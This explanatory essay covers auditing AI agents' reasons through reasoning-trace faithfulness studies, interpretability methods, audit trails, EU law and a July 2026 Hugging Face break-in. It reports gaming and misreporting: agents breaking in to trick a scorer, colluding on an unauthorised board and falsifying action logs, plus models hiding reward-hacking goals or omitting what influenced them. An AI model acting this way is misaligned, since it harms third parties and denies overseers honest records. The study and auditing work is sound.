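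The robot arm study handles this problem better than most. Trinh and colleagues inserted correct reasoning that the policy had generated for the same image under the correct instruction. Even so, the insertion may have had some effect. When they reinserted a piece of the policy's reasoning unedited, the next movement changed slightly, by up to about a quarter of its largest directional component. They checked this only once. A better control would reinsert unedited reasoning throughout the test and compare the success rates.

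The objection weakens negative results more than positive ones. If the inserted text names the right object and the robot does better on all ten tasks, the text's strangeness can't easily explain the improvement. But if a model ignores an edit, it may normally rely on its reasoning and have ignored this particular sentence because it looked wrong. This doubt applies to Khanzadeh's violation rates of 92% and 96%.

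### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can avoid strange traces by changing the question and letting the model write its own reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning often did not mention the hint.

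The hospital agent would fail this test if it recommended the drug because the senior consultant liked it but left that reason out of its written steps. But a hint study doesn't show that the written steps had no influence. The consultant's opinion may have led the agent to write a one-sided analysis, which then led to the recommendation. The trace would then be a cause of the decision but still mislead the reader about what prompted it. To separate these possibilities, an auditor would have to remove the consultant's opinion but keep the analysis, and then do the reverse.

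### Which cases to count

A faithfulness percentage also depends on which cases researchers count. Chen and colleagues counted cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, while other researchers have sometimes counted only cases where the model answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, October 2026) argues that counting only correct answers can make a model look more faithful than it is.

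Models received arithmetic problems with several linked steps, each in three versions. Suppose the original problem is to add 3 and 4, double the result and subtract 5, which gives 9. The intervention version sets the first result to 10 instead of 7, so the right answer becomes 15. The placebo version changes only the wording, perhaps from "double" to "multiply by two", so the answer should stay at 9. A model complies with the intervention if it gives the new right answer.

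The model GLM-5.3 complied on 50.7% of 1,000 problems. Among the 515 problems whose original version it had answered correctly, it complied on 58.1%. Counting only those problems would therefore overstate its compliance by 7.4 percentage points. Pan and Pan show that the gap always equals

Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here C is 1 if the model answers the original correctly, and A is 1 if it complies with the intervention. The covariance measures how much the two vary together. GLM-5.3 did both on about 299 problems, so the covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038. Dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074.

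Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points. Only the gaps of 6.0 and 7.4 were individually significant, but the pooled result was also significant. One likely reason for the gap is that problems with fewer steps are easier in both versions. Differences in the number of steps accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained.

Shortcuts could also produce a gap, because a model might get the original right by copying a clue in the question that no longer fits after the intervention. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main tests, but their method could miss a model that used a correct clue without acknowledging it.

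The criticism is sound, and researchers can address it by counting every case where they can work out the right response. But the experiment is weak evidence about written reasoning because Pan and Pan changed the problem rather than the trace. A model can comply by solving the new problem, whether or not its written steps contributed, so better performance on the new version is to be expected when the model could solve the original. The placebo might have shown how much of a model's failure came from unreliability, but Pan and Pan used it to check the problems rather than to score the models.

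The refund auditor has another reason to count every decision, including the wrong ones. If the agent bases refunds on how angry customers are, its wrong decisions would include refunds to angry customers whose parcels came on time. Leaving those out would remove some of the best evidence that it does so.

### Tasks that need written steps

The best defence of reasoning traces is that a model can't do some tasks without writing things down. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the theoretical argument for this. A language model produces each word, or part of a word, by passing numbers through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out in one pass. A search may take any number of steps, each depending on the result of the one before, so a single pass can't handle searches in general.

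A model can get around the limit by writing down a partial result, reading it back on the next pass and continuing. In an idealised setting, a model that can write n steps can carry out any computation that a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) finishes in n steps.

If a task is too hard for a model to do in one pass, it has to do part of the computation in its written steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues applied this idea to safety in 2025, arguing that when a model needs written reasoning to do a task, a monitor (a person or another AI system that reads the trace) can see some of what it is doing. According to Trinh and colleagues, Emmons's team also found that forcing a wrong intermediate step into the reasoning changed the final answer to match. The maths results from Khanzadeh and from Scalena and colleagues are consistent with this, since changing the working often changed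 the answer.

Suppose the refund agent has to calculate what the shop owes on an order that came in nine parcels, with two discounts and a partial return. Its written calculations are probably good evidence of how it reached the amount, even if they leave something out. But the agent doesn't need to write out any steps to decide whether to refund one late parcel. It could react to the customer's angry tone in a single pass and never mention it. The same trace could therefore contain calculations that determined the size of a refund and a stated reason that had no effect on the decision to grant it.

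This limits the defence where an auditor may need it most, because a simple bias takes very little computation. Even when an agent has to write its reasoning down, a reader may misunderstand it. Trinh and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Shikhar Shiromani and Leo Richter, who found that monitors' performance collapsed on exactly the inputs where no other defence remained.

Monitoring can also become harder from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this had happened with the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The report is credible because a developer has little reason to exaggerate such a problem in its own product. A more capable model may also do in one pass what an earlier one had to write out. The auditor should therefore repeat the editing tests if the shop replaces the model behind its refund agent, even if the new agent's traces look like the old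 ones.

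## What can experiments inside the network establish?

Editing an agent's written reasoning can show that the text affects what the agent does, but not how the network turns its input into an action. Someone with access to the network's weights can also change the activations partway through a calculation and see what happens to the output. This could help settle whether the refund agent responds to hostility in general or only to capital letters and swear words.

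### Swapping activations between two inputs

A researcher can test whether a network follows a particular algorithm by making matching changes to both. If changing a step of the algorithm always affects the answer in the same way as changing the corresponding part of the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The algorithm is a small structural causal model with no randomness.

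Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that a certain group of neurons holds S. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and works out what this algorithm would do.

| Input | S | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 15 |
| Base, with S taken from the source | 9 | 12 |

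Next, the researcher runs the network on the source, records those neurons' activations, and copies them into the network while it processes the base. If the claim is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12 instead of 6. An output of 6 would mean the copied activations made no difference. An output of 15 would suggest that the neurons hold the full sum rather than S.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. The researcher repeats it with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. On a yes-or-no task, a network that answered at random would already score about 50%.

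Even perfect accuracy can't show that only one algorithm fits. The network might keep a, b and c in three separate neurons and add them all at once at the end. Copying the values of the first two neurons from the source then gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the researcher predicted. A colleague who thinks the network starts with b + c can copy the values of the last two neurons and get 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as the colleague predicted. Both algorithms pass the test for every pair of inputs, although the network never computes a + b or b + c as a separate step.

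*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general result by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who showed that many algorithms can fit the same network. Similarly, two rules could explain every decision in the refund log. Looking inside the network gives the auditor more evidence, but that evidence may still fit more than one explanation.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

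A real network may spread a quantity like S over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Since nobody knows the right map in advance, they usually train one until swaps in the network produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. They then measure accuracy on pairs they didn't use in training.

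Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in this method do little more than rotate the coordinates. They assume that networks encode information linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that assumption.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
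- No layer loses any information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has room to arrange the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself. The activations still contain everything about the input, so the map can compute from them the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, then supply activations that make the network produce that answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

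They also tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first two matched, whether the last two matched, and whether those two answers agreed. Accuracy with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the intermediate answers, but accuracy with non-linear maps was nearly perfect in every layer. In the best of five runs, the most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so that score can't be evidence that a network follows the algorithm.

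The language models in the second experiment had to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm first checks the order in which the names appear and then picks the right name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes, and the match was perfect when the weights were random. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

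One reply is to use only linear maps. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and accuracy with a linear map roughly followed the model's own performance. With an eight-layer non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. They lean towards the linear hypothesis for this task but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

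Another reply, and I think the better safeguard, is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the non-linear map failed. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, because in the task with lists of numbers, even maps trained on random networks worked on test pairs that weren't used in training. Researchers can also run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, since a score of 90% on the real network is weak evidence if the untrained one scores 85%.

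The theorem also guarantees only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies the first list and works out everything else in one step. Their non-linear maps never got much above 50% accuracy, probably because the maps were too small. Low accuracy may therefore reflect the map rather than the network, so researchers need to report which maps they allowed along with the accuracy.

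### Tracing an addition

Causal abstraction involves starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Researchers at Anthropic instead tried to discover the steps a model takes on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

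A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so the researchers trained a "replacement model" that imitates much of the original using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number that ends in 5. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, with arrows showing how the active features affect each other and the next word. They then removed the minor parts and grouped related features by hand.

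Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two steps.

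When Claude added 36 and 59, the graph had two parallel paths. One estimated the total by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get about 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

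That method is correct and gives 95, so nobody could tell from the explanation that Claude had used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to add through adjustments to its weights. Nothing in this process requires the model's explanation to match the method it uses.

The graphs can also show where written reasoning came from. In another case, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The graph showed Claude working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's written steps consistently led to those instead. The graph didn't show why Claude used the suggested answer, because the method doesn't explain attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier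 words to draw on.

### How much the graphs covered

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In about half of the poems they examined, they found signs that Claude plans its rhymes in advance. The published examples are successes, which the researchers call a biased sample.

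Almost every prompt involved several parallel mechanisms, so removing one may leave the answer unchanged because another takes over, as Billy's rock would have. The researchers also had to add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to the graphs for activity that the replacement model didn't reproduce. An audit could therefore miss an important cause that acts through an error node or through attention, because it would have no readable label.

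Their study of a model with a hidden goal is closer to an actual audit. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it did so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature related to these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversation format from the same text. After writing a poem, the model often added an unrequested verse about the task. Suppressing the features related to the biases reduced the probability that it would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

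However, the researchers already knew about the hidden goal. They also found that when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from paths that didn't involve these features. The model had apparently learned some of its bad behaviors directly, so an auditor who found the hidden goal would still have missed the main cause of the chocolate recommendation.

### Swapping a thought that the model hasn't written

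Since then, researchers have become better at testing intermediate steps systematically. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds patterns of activation associated with words the model is ready to say. The lens is based on an average:

J = E[ ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(earlier layer) ]

h stands for the activations at a layer, and the fraction measures how much a small change in the earlier layer alters the final layer, at the same point in the text or later. The researchers averaged this over a thousand prompts, so the result reflects what a pattern usually leads the model to output rather than its effect in one context. Combining J with the model's final step, which turns activations into words, gives a pattern for each word in the vocabulary.

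On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with one unstated step each, replacing that step produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

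The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the pattern for "ant" might simply contain some of the pattern for "6". Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it computed the number of legs.

The researchers also measured the activations for the unspoken step without using the lens, and split them into a part the lens patterns could explain and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from influencing the lens part in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. This is good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses, not just something researchers can read from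 its activations.

The method still misses a lot. In a broader test, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another and asked various questions about it. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The basic lens also covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss an idea that takes several words to express.

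A more serious problem is that the model doesn't use these patterns for everything. In one experiment, researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, although only the answer about the author depended on it. Anthropic also reports that when its researchers stopped Claude from using these patterns altogether, it still interacted normally but lost its higher-order functions.

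The refund agent might likewise respond to anger automatically, in which case replacing "angry" with "calm" would change nothing. The auditor doesn't know beforehand whether a refund decision involves deliberate reasoning, automatic processing or both.

### Removing features shared by reasoning and answering

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, apply internal experiments to written reasoning. They had five open models answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, then identified which features were active at the answer in both runs. The researchers removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell:

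Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features removed)

This table gives the average fall across layers for three of the models, in percentage points:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 37.1 | 81.0 | 92.4 |
| Science questions that need background facts | 27.5 | 59.7 | 79.8 |
| Logic questions | 14.5 | 35.6 | 64.2 |
| Maths word problems | 3.7 | 12.3 | 16.9 |

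Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. For most models, the effect often peaked in the middle to late layers, and in Llama it differed by up to 30 percentage points between neighbouring layers. A result from only one layer could therefore be misleading.

The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some features that affected the answer corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude, with good support from the experiment, that finding the same concepts in both runs isn't enough and that researchers need to test whether the answer depends on them.

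It is weaker evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. Suppose a model picks its answer straight from the question and then writes reasoning to match. It would probably use many of the same features with and without the reasoning, and removing them would lower the probability of the answer. The model could then get a high score even though its written steps had no influence on the answer. Wang and colleagues say they measure the reuse of causally important features and don't claim to have settled whether the reasoning is faithful.

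They also counted only questions on which both runs gave the same answer. This avoids confusing faithfulness with improved performance, but it leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the answer and so most clearly mattered. The low scores for maths are also hard to interpret, because the probability of an answer can't fall by more than its starting value. A model that was unsure of its direct answer would get a low score whatever effect its features had.

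Wang and colleagues contrast their method with one by Xi Chen and colleagues, who add features from a run with reasoning to a run without it. Adding features tests whether they can push the model towards an answer, while removing them tests whether the answer depends on them. An auditor would ideally do both, because a feature that can cause a refund may have played no part in the refund under investigation.

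### Auditing a long agent run

An auditor first needs access to the network, because these experiments involve reading and changing its activations, which customers of a closed model normally can't do. Anthropic ran the studies of Claude, and an auditor of an agent built on Claude would have to rely on Anthropic to run similar tests. Open models are easier to examine, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

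The length of the run is another problem. An attribution graph explains one word, or part of a word, in one context. A run with 200 tool calls might contain 100,000 such words and word parts, and the graphs don't show which ones an auditor should examine. Feature removal is faster, at about 15 seconds per test in Wang and colleagues' setup. At that speed, testing 200 actions at 30 layers each would take 25 hours. That might be practical, but larger models and longer inputs would take more time, and the auditor would have 6,000 scores that don't show whether the written reasoning had any influence.

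These methods are more useful for a narrow question about a single decision. Suppose rewriting the messages has already shown that the refund agent bases its decision on anger. The auditor could then look for activations that represent hostility, copy them from an angry message into the processing of a calm one, and predict a refund. Next, the auditor could try messages worded quite differently, such as a threat of legal action in coldly polite language. If swaps from those messages also produced refunds, the agent would probably be responding to hostility in general. The auditor should choose the type of alignment map in advance and repeat the procedure on an untrained network.

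A positive result from such a test would be fairly strong evidence about that decision. A negative result would be much weaker evidence, because anger could still affect the refund through a parallel path, through attention, or through features that the tools don't capture. An auditor can already use these methods to show that an agent's explanation is wrong, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude's account of how it adds numbers, but can't yet use them to get good evidence that a refund had no hidden reason.

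## What must an audit trail record to show why an agent acted?

An auditor can rewrite an angry message or swap a network's activations only if somebody kept the message and the model. The records an organisation makes while its agent works therefore limit what anyone can later find out about a decision.

Most organisations keep a log, which lists what happened and when. Some also build a provenance graph, which links each output to its inputs. A causal audit trail goes further by recording what would have changed the outcome and how this was established.

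### One refund in three records

Suppose a customer writes an angry message at 14:02. The agent looks up the delivery record, which shows that the parcel came three days late, and the order, which shows a price of €40. It opens the shop's rules, writes that late parcels qualify for a refund, and pays €40 at 14:03.

An auditor can tell from a log which version of the agent was running, what it looked up and how much it refunded. If the log includes the rules, the auditor can also check that they allowed the refund. But the lookup doesn't show that the delivery record affected the decision, because the agent would have looked it up even if only the customer's tone had mattered.

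A provenance graph is most useful for steps that ordinary software carries out. If the payment tool copied the €40 from the order, an auditor who finds a wrong amount can follow the arrow from the payment back to the order. The graph is less useful for explaining the decision to pay, which came from a language model that had the message, the delivery record and the rules together in its input. An accurate graph has an arrow from each of them to the refund whether the agent goes by the late delivery or by the anger in the message, so the auditor can't tell from the graph which one it used.

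For a causal audit trail, somebody has to run a test. A language model may act differently each time it gets the same input, so suppose the auditor runs each version of the case 20 times:

| Message | Delivery record | Refunds in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | Late | 20 |
| Calm | Late | 2 |
| Angry | On time | 19 |
| Calm | On time | 0 |

This would be good evidence that the agent paid because of the anger. The trail should record the result, the rewritten messages, the number of runs and the agent's version, so that an outsider can repeat the test or argue that the rewriting removed more than the tone.

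Nobody can test everything an agent does this way. Testing each of 50 recorded items in one run 20 times would take 1,000 reruns, not counting combinations of items. A sensible organisation would test only disputed decisions and keep what it would need to test the others later.

### What a later test needs

Restoring a run to an earlier step and letting the agent continue from there is called replay. It requires at least four things:

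- **The exact state.** This covers everything in the agent's input at that step, including hidden instructions and saved notes, and the contents of any files or databases it could reach.
- **The model version**, with the versions of the instructions and tools. A provider may change or withdraw a model within months.
- **The tool results.** The courier might correct the delivery record the next day, so looking it up again could give the agent a different answer.
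- **The sampling settings.** A language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks partly at random. These settings control how random the choice is.

Even with all four, two runs may differ, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. This is another reason to repeat each test.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that many logs hold enough information to reproduce a decision but not to evaluate whether it was appropriate. A log records what the system saw, which may differ from the truth. If the courier's data wrongly shows a parcel as on time and the customer doesn't complain, the refusal looks exactly like a correct one in the shop's records.

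### A ledger for a model's whole life

An agent's behaviour can also change because someone modified the agent. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version was live, what instructions it had and who approved it, but the answers are spread across configuration files and email threads.

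The proposed remedy is a single ledger that covers a model from training to daily use. Software records technical events, such as the start of a training run, an evaluation, a deployment or a change of settings. People add approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations (for example, that the bank has a licence for its data), along with the reasons for each decision and its scope. Every entry has a time, an actor, an event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

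To make tampering visible, the software gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters the date of an approval, an auditor who recomputes the fingerprints will find that they no longer match the recorded ones.

The chain alone does not expose tampering by someone who controls the whole file. That person can alter an entry and recompute every later fingerprint, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. To detect this, an outsider needs a recent fingerprint or a signature they can check. Ojewale and colleagues recommend signatures and outside timestamps for stronger versions, but their demonstration uses only the chain.

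The demonstration also stores fingerprints of users' requests and the model's responses, with at most a short preview of the text. This protects privacy, but nobody can recover a message from its fingerprint, so a shop that kept only fingerprints could not test whether a calmer message would have changed the refund. To run that test, the shop would have to keep the text in fuller logs with stricter access, which the design allows entries to point to.

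Ojewale and colleagues say that their audit trails establish the order of events but not what caused them. They demonstrated the ledger with a small software library and two invented scenarios, and left studies with auditors to future work.

### The Auditability Card

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object in *Auditable Agents* that this ledger tracks the model's life cycle and misses most of what happens during an agent's run. In their example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the first draft, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the check.

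They propose an Auditability Card, on which developers answer six questions about their system:

1. Which actions does it record?
2. Which phases of a run does the record cover, including retries and approvals?
3. Which rules can someone check from the record?
4. How much of the chain of responsibility can someone recover?
5. What protects the record from changes?
6. What happens if logs are missing?

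The third question matters because if a rule depends on information that no relevant entry contains, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied. The paper gives a simple proof of this. For example, if a manager has to approve refunds over €100, a log with no field for approvals can't show whether any of those refunds complied, even if it lists a million of them.

The evidence for the card comes from tools that the same researchers built. One tool checks and signs a record of each tool call before the call runs. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so detailed recording seems to slow agents little. It also stopped all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Another tool found 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects, which suggests that the projects' records would be unreliable but doesn't measure how well anyone could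 audit them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a complete audit of any one system, and no auditors tried the card.

The card is a good way to compare products, but it would not show why the refund agent acted. On the card, "responsibility" means who passed the work to whom. In this case, the customer passed it to the agent, which passed it to the payment tool. A shop could answer all six questions correctly and still not know whether the customer's tone affected the agent's decision. A seventh question about what the system keeps for replay would help.

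### Linking claims to evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that copies the messages, tool calls and results from an agent's session. A language model then groups these into pieces of work and larger phases, and draws labelled arrows between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can pick a claim in the agent's final report and follow the arrows back to the file or test behind it.

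In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for working with graphs. The reviewer could see that the first version had passed its tests before the agent looked into how the function should handle missing nodes. The agent then added a safeguard and a second test. Its final report mentioned only one passing test run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

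A "supports" arrow means that one item is evidence for another, not that it caused it. In the refund run, the delivery record supports the claim that the parcel was late, so the graph should have that arrow even if the agent paid because the customer was angry. The reviewer learns that the refund was justified, but not whether the justification led the agent to pay it.

Kim and colleagues warn that the arrows and groupings are a model's interpretation and may be wrong, so their system keeps the original records open beside the graph. They demonstrated it on two sessions but did not measure whether it helped reviewers.

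### Why rule engines are easier to audit

If a shop's fixed program has the rule "refund if late", the rule is both the instruction and the reason for the refund. Solozobov rated four kinds of system on six types of evidence: the context of a decision, its logic, its thresholds, its quality, any overrides, and its timing. Each system's score is the share of this evidence it provides without extra recording equipment.

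| System | Share of evidence available |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.83 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 0.50 |
| Machine learning with a human reviewer | 0.17 |
| Several cooperating AI agents | 0.00 |

Cooperating agents do so badly because there may be no single point where a decision is made. One agent splits up a task and hands the parts to others, each of which sees only some of the context. Their logs record effects, such as a payment, but not why the system treated the payment as authorised. Suppose one agent summarises a complaint, a second checks the delivery and a third decides on the refund. If the summary leaves out that the customer gave the wrong address, the third agent's log will show a sensible decision based on the information it had. The error occurred two steps earlier, and another company may hold the record of that step.

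One person assigned the scores by judgement, without involving auditors or examining running systems. Counting partly available evidence as half raises the agents' score from zero to 0.17. The zero applies only to systems in which agents delegate to each other, so a single refund agent with a few fixed tools should score higher.

I think the comparison is somewhat unfair to agents in another way. Machine learning gets full marks for logic because someone can store the network and reproduce its output, even though nobody can tell from the network why it produced that output. A shop could do much the same with an agent built on an open model if it saved the state and the sampling settings, so part of the gap comes from companies keeping their models closed.

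### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires records for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't qualify.

Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 13 requires that organisations using a system be able to interpret its output, and that the instructions describe any features that help explain that output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop the system.

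Article 86 gives people significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

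The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as poor. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

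None of these rules requires an account of the computation inside a network. Article 12 requires a log, and the other articles are about whether people can understand and control a system. But the words "actually applied" are hard to reconcile with an explanation that is merely plausible. If a company refuses people for one reason and tells them another, then even a clearly worded explanation doesn't describe the principles it applied.

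The court's suggestion about different data is close to the auditor's test with calm and angry messages, and an organisation can't carry it out from a log of events alone. Under a rule such as "refund if late or angry", an organisation that changes only one thing at a time can miss both causes when both conditions hold. The law doesn't specify how to test whether an explanation is true.

### The Hugging Face investigation

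A much harder test of agents' records came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research study the records at its offices for six days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning traces. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, and about 700 joined the attack.

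OpenAI's earlier account, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it. Redwood's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' reasoning. Some agents wrote instead that they wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure they could share.

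Other facts support METR's conclusion. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for genuine solutions. They had also found a shortcut that produced the right answers, but they believed that a program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for using it. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the shortcut would have earned full marks. An investigator who had only a list of the agents' actions and a correct description of the test could hardly have worked out why they kept going, because the mistaken belief was in their reasoning traces and messages.

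The agents tried to falsify the records of their actions but made little effort to falsify their reasoning, which makes the reasoning somewhat more credible. It could still be incomplete. When Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions, they found that models often leave out things that influenced them.

The records of actions were less reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A chain of fingerprints would have preserved the false entries, so the recording has to happen somewhere the agent can't reach.

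Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, and METR estimates that it had records of slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on the board. Even a basic log should include timestamps, but the individual actions had none, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and its summary of one malicious act did not make clear that the agent had disguised it as harmless. METR says it can't rule out that Sol lied. The finding about motives therefore rests partly on a model's interpretation, as LEDGER's arrows do, but people have much less opportunity to check it.

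Outsiders can check even less, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and the rest are paraphrases. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's own report contains almost no verbatim reasoning. A reader commenting on the web version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argues that investigators of serious AI incidents need the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

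OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This should produce better records, but those records alone won't show which of an agent's reasons led to its actions.

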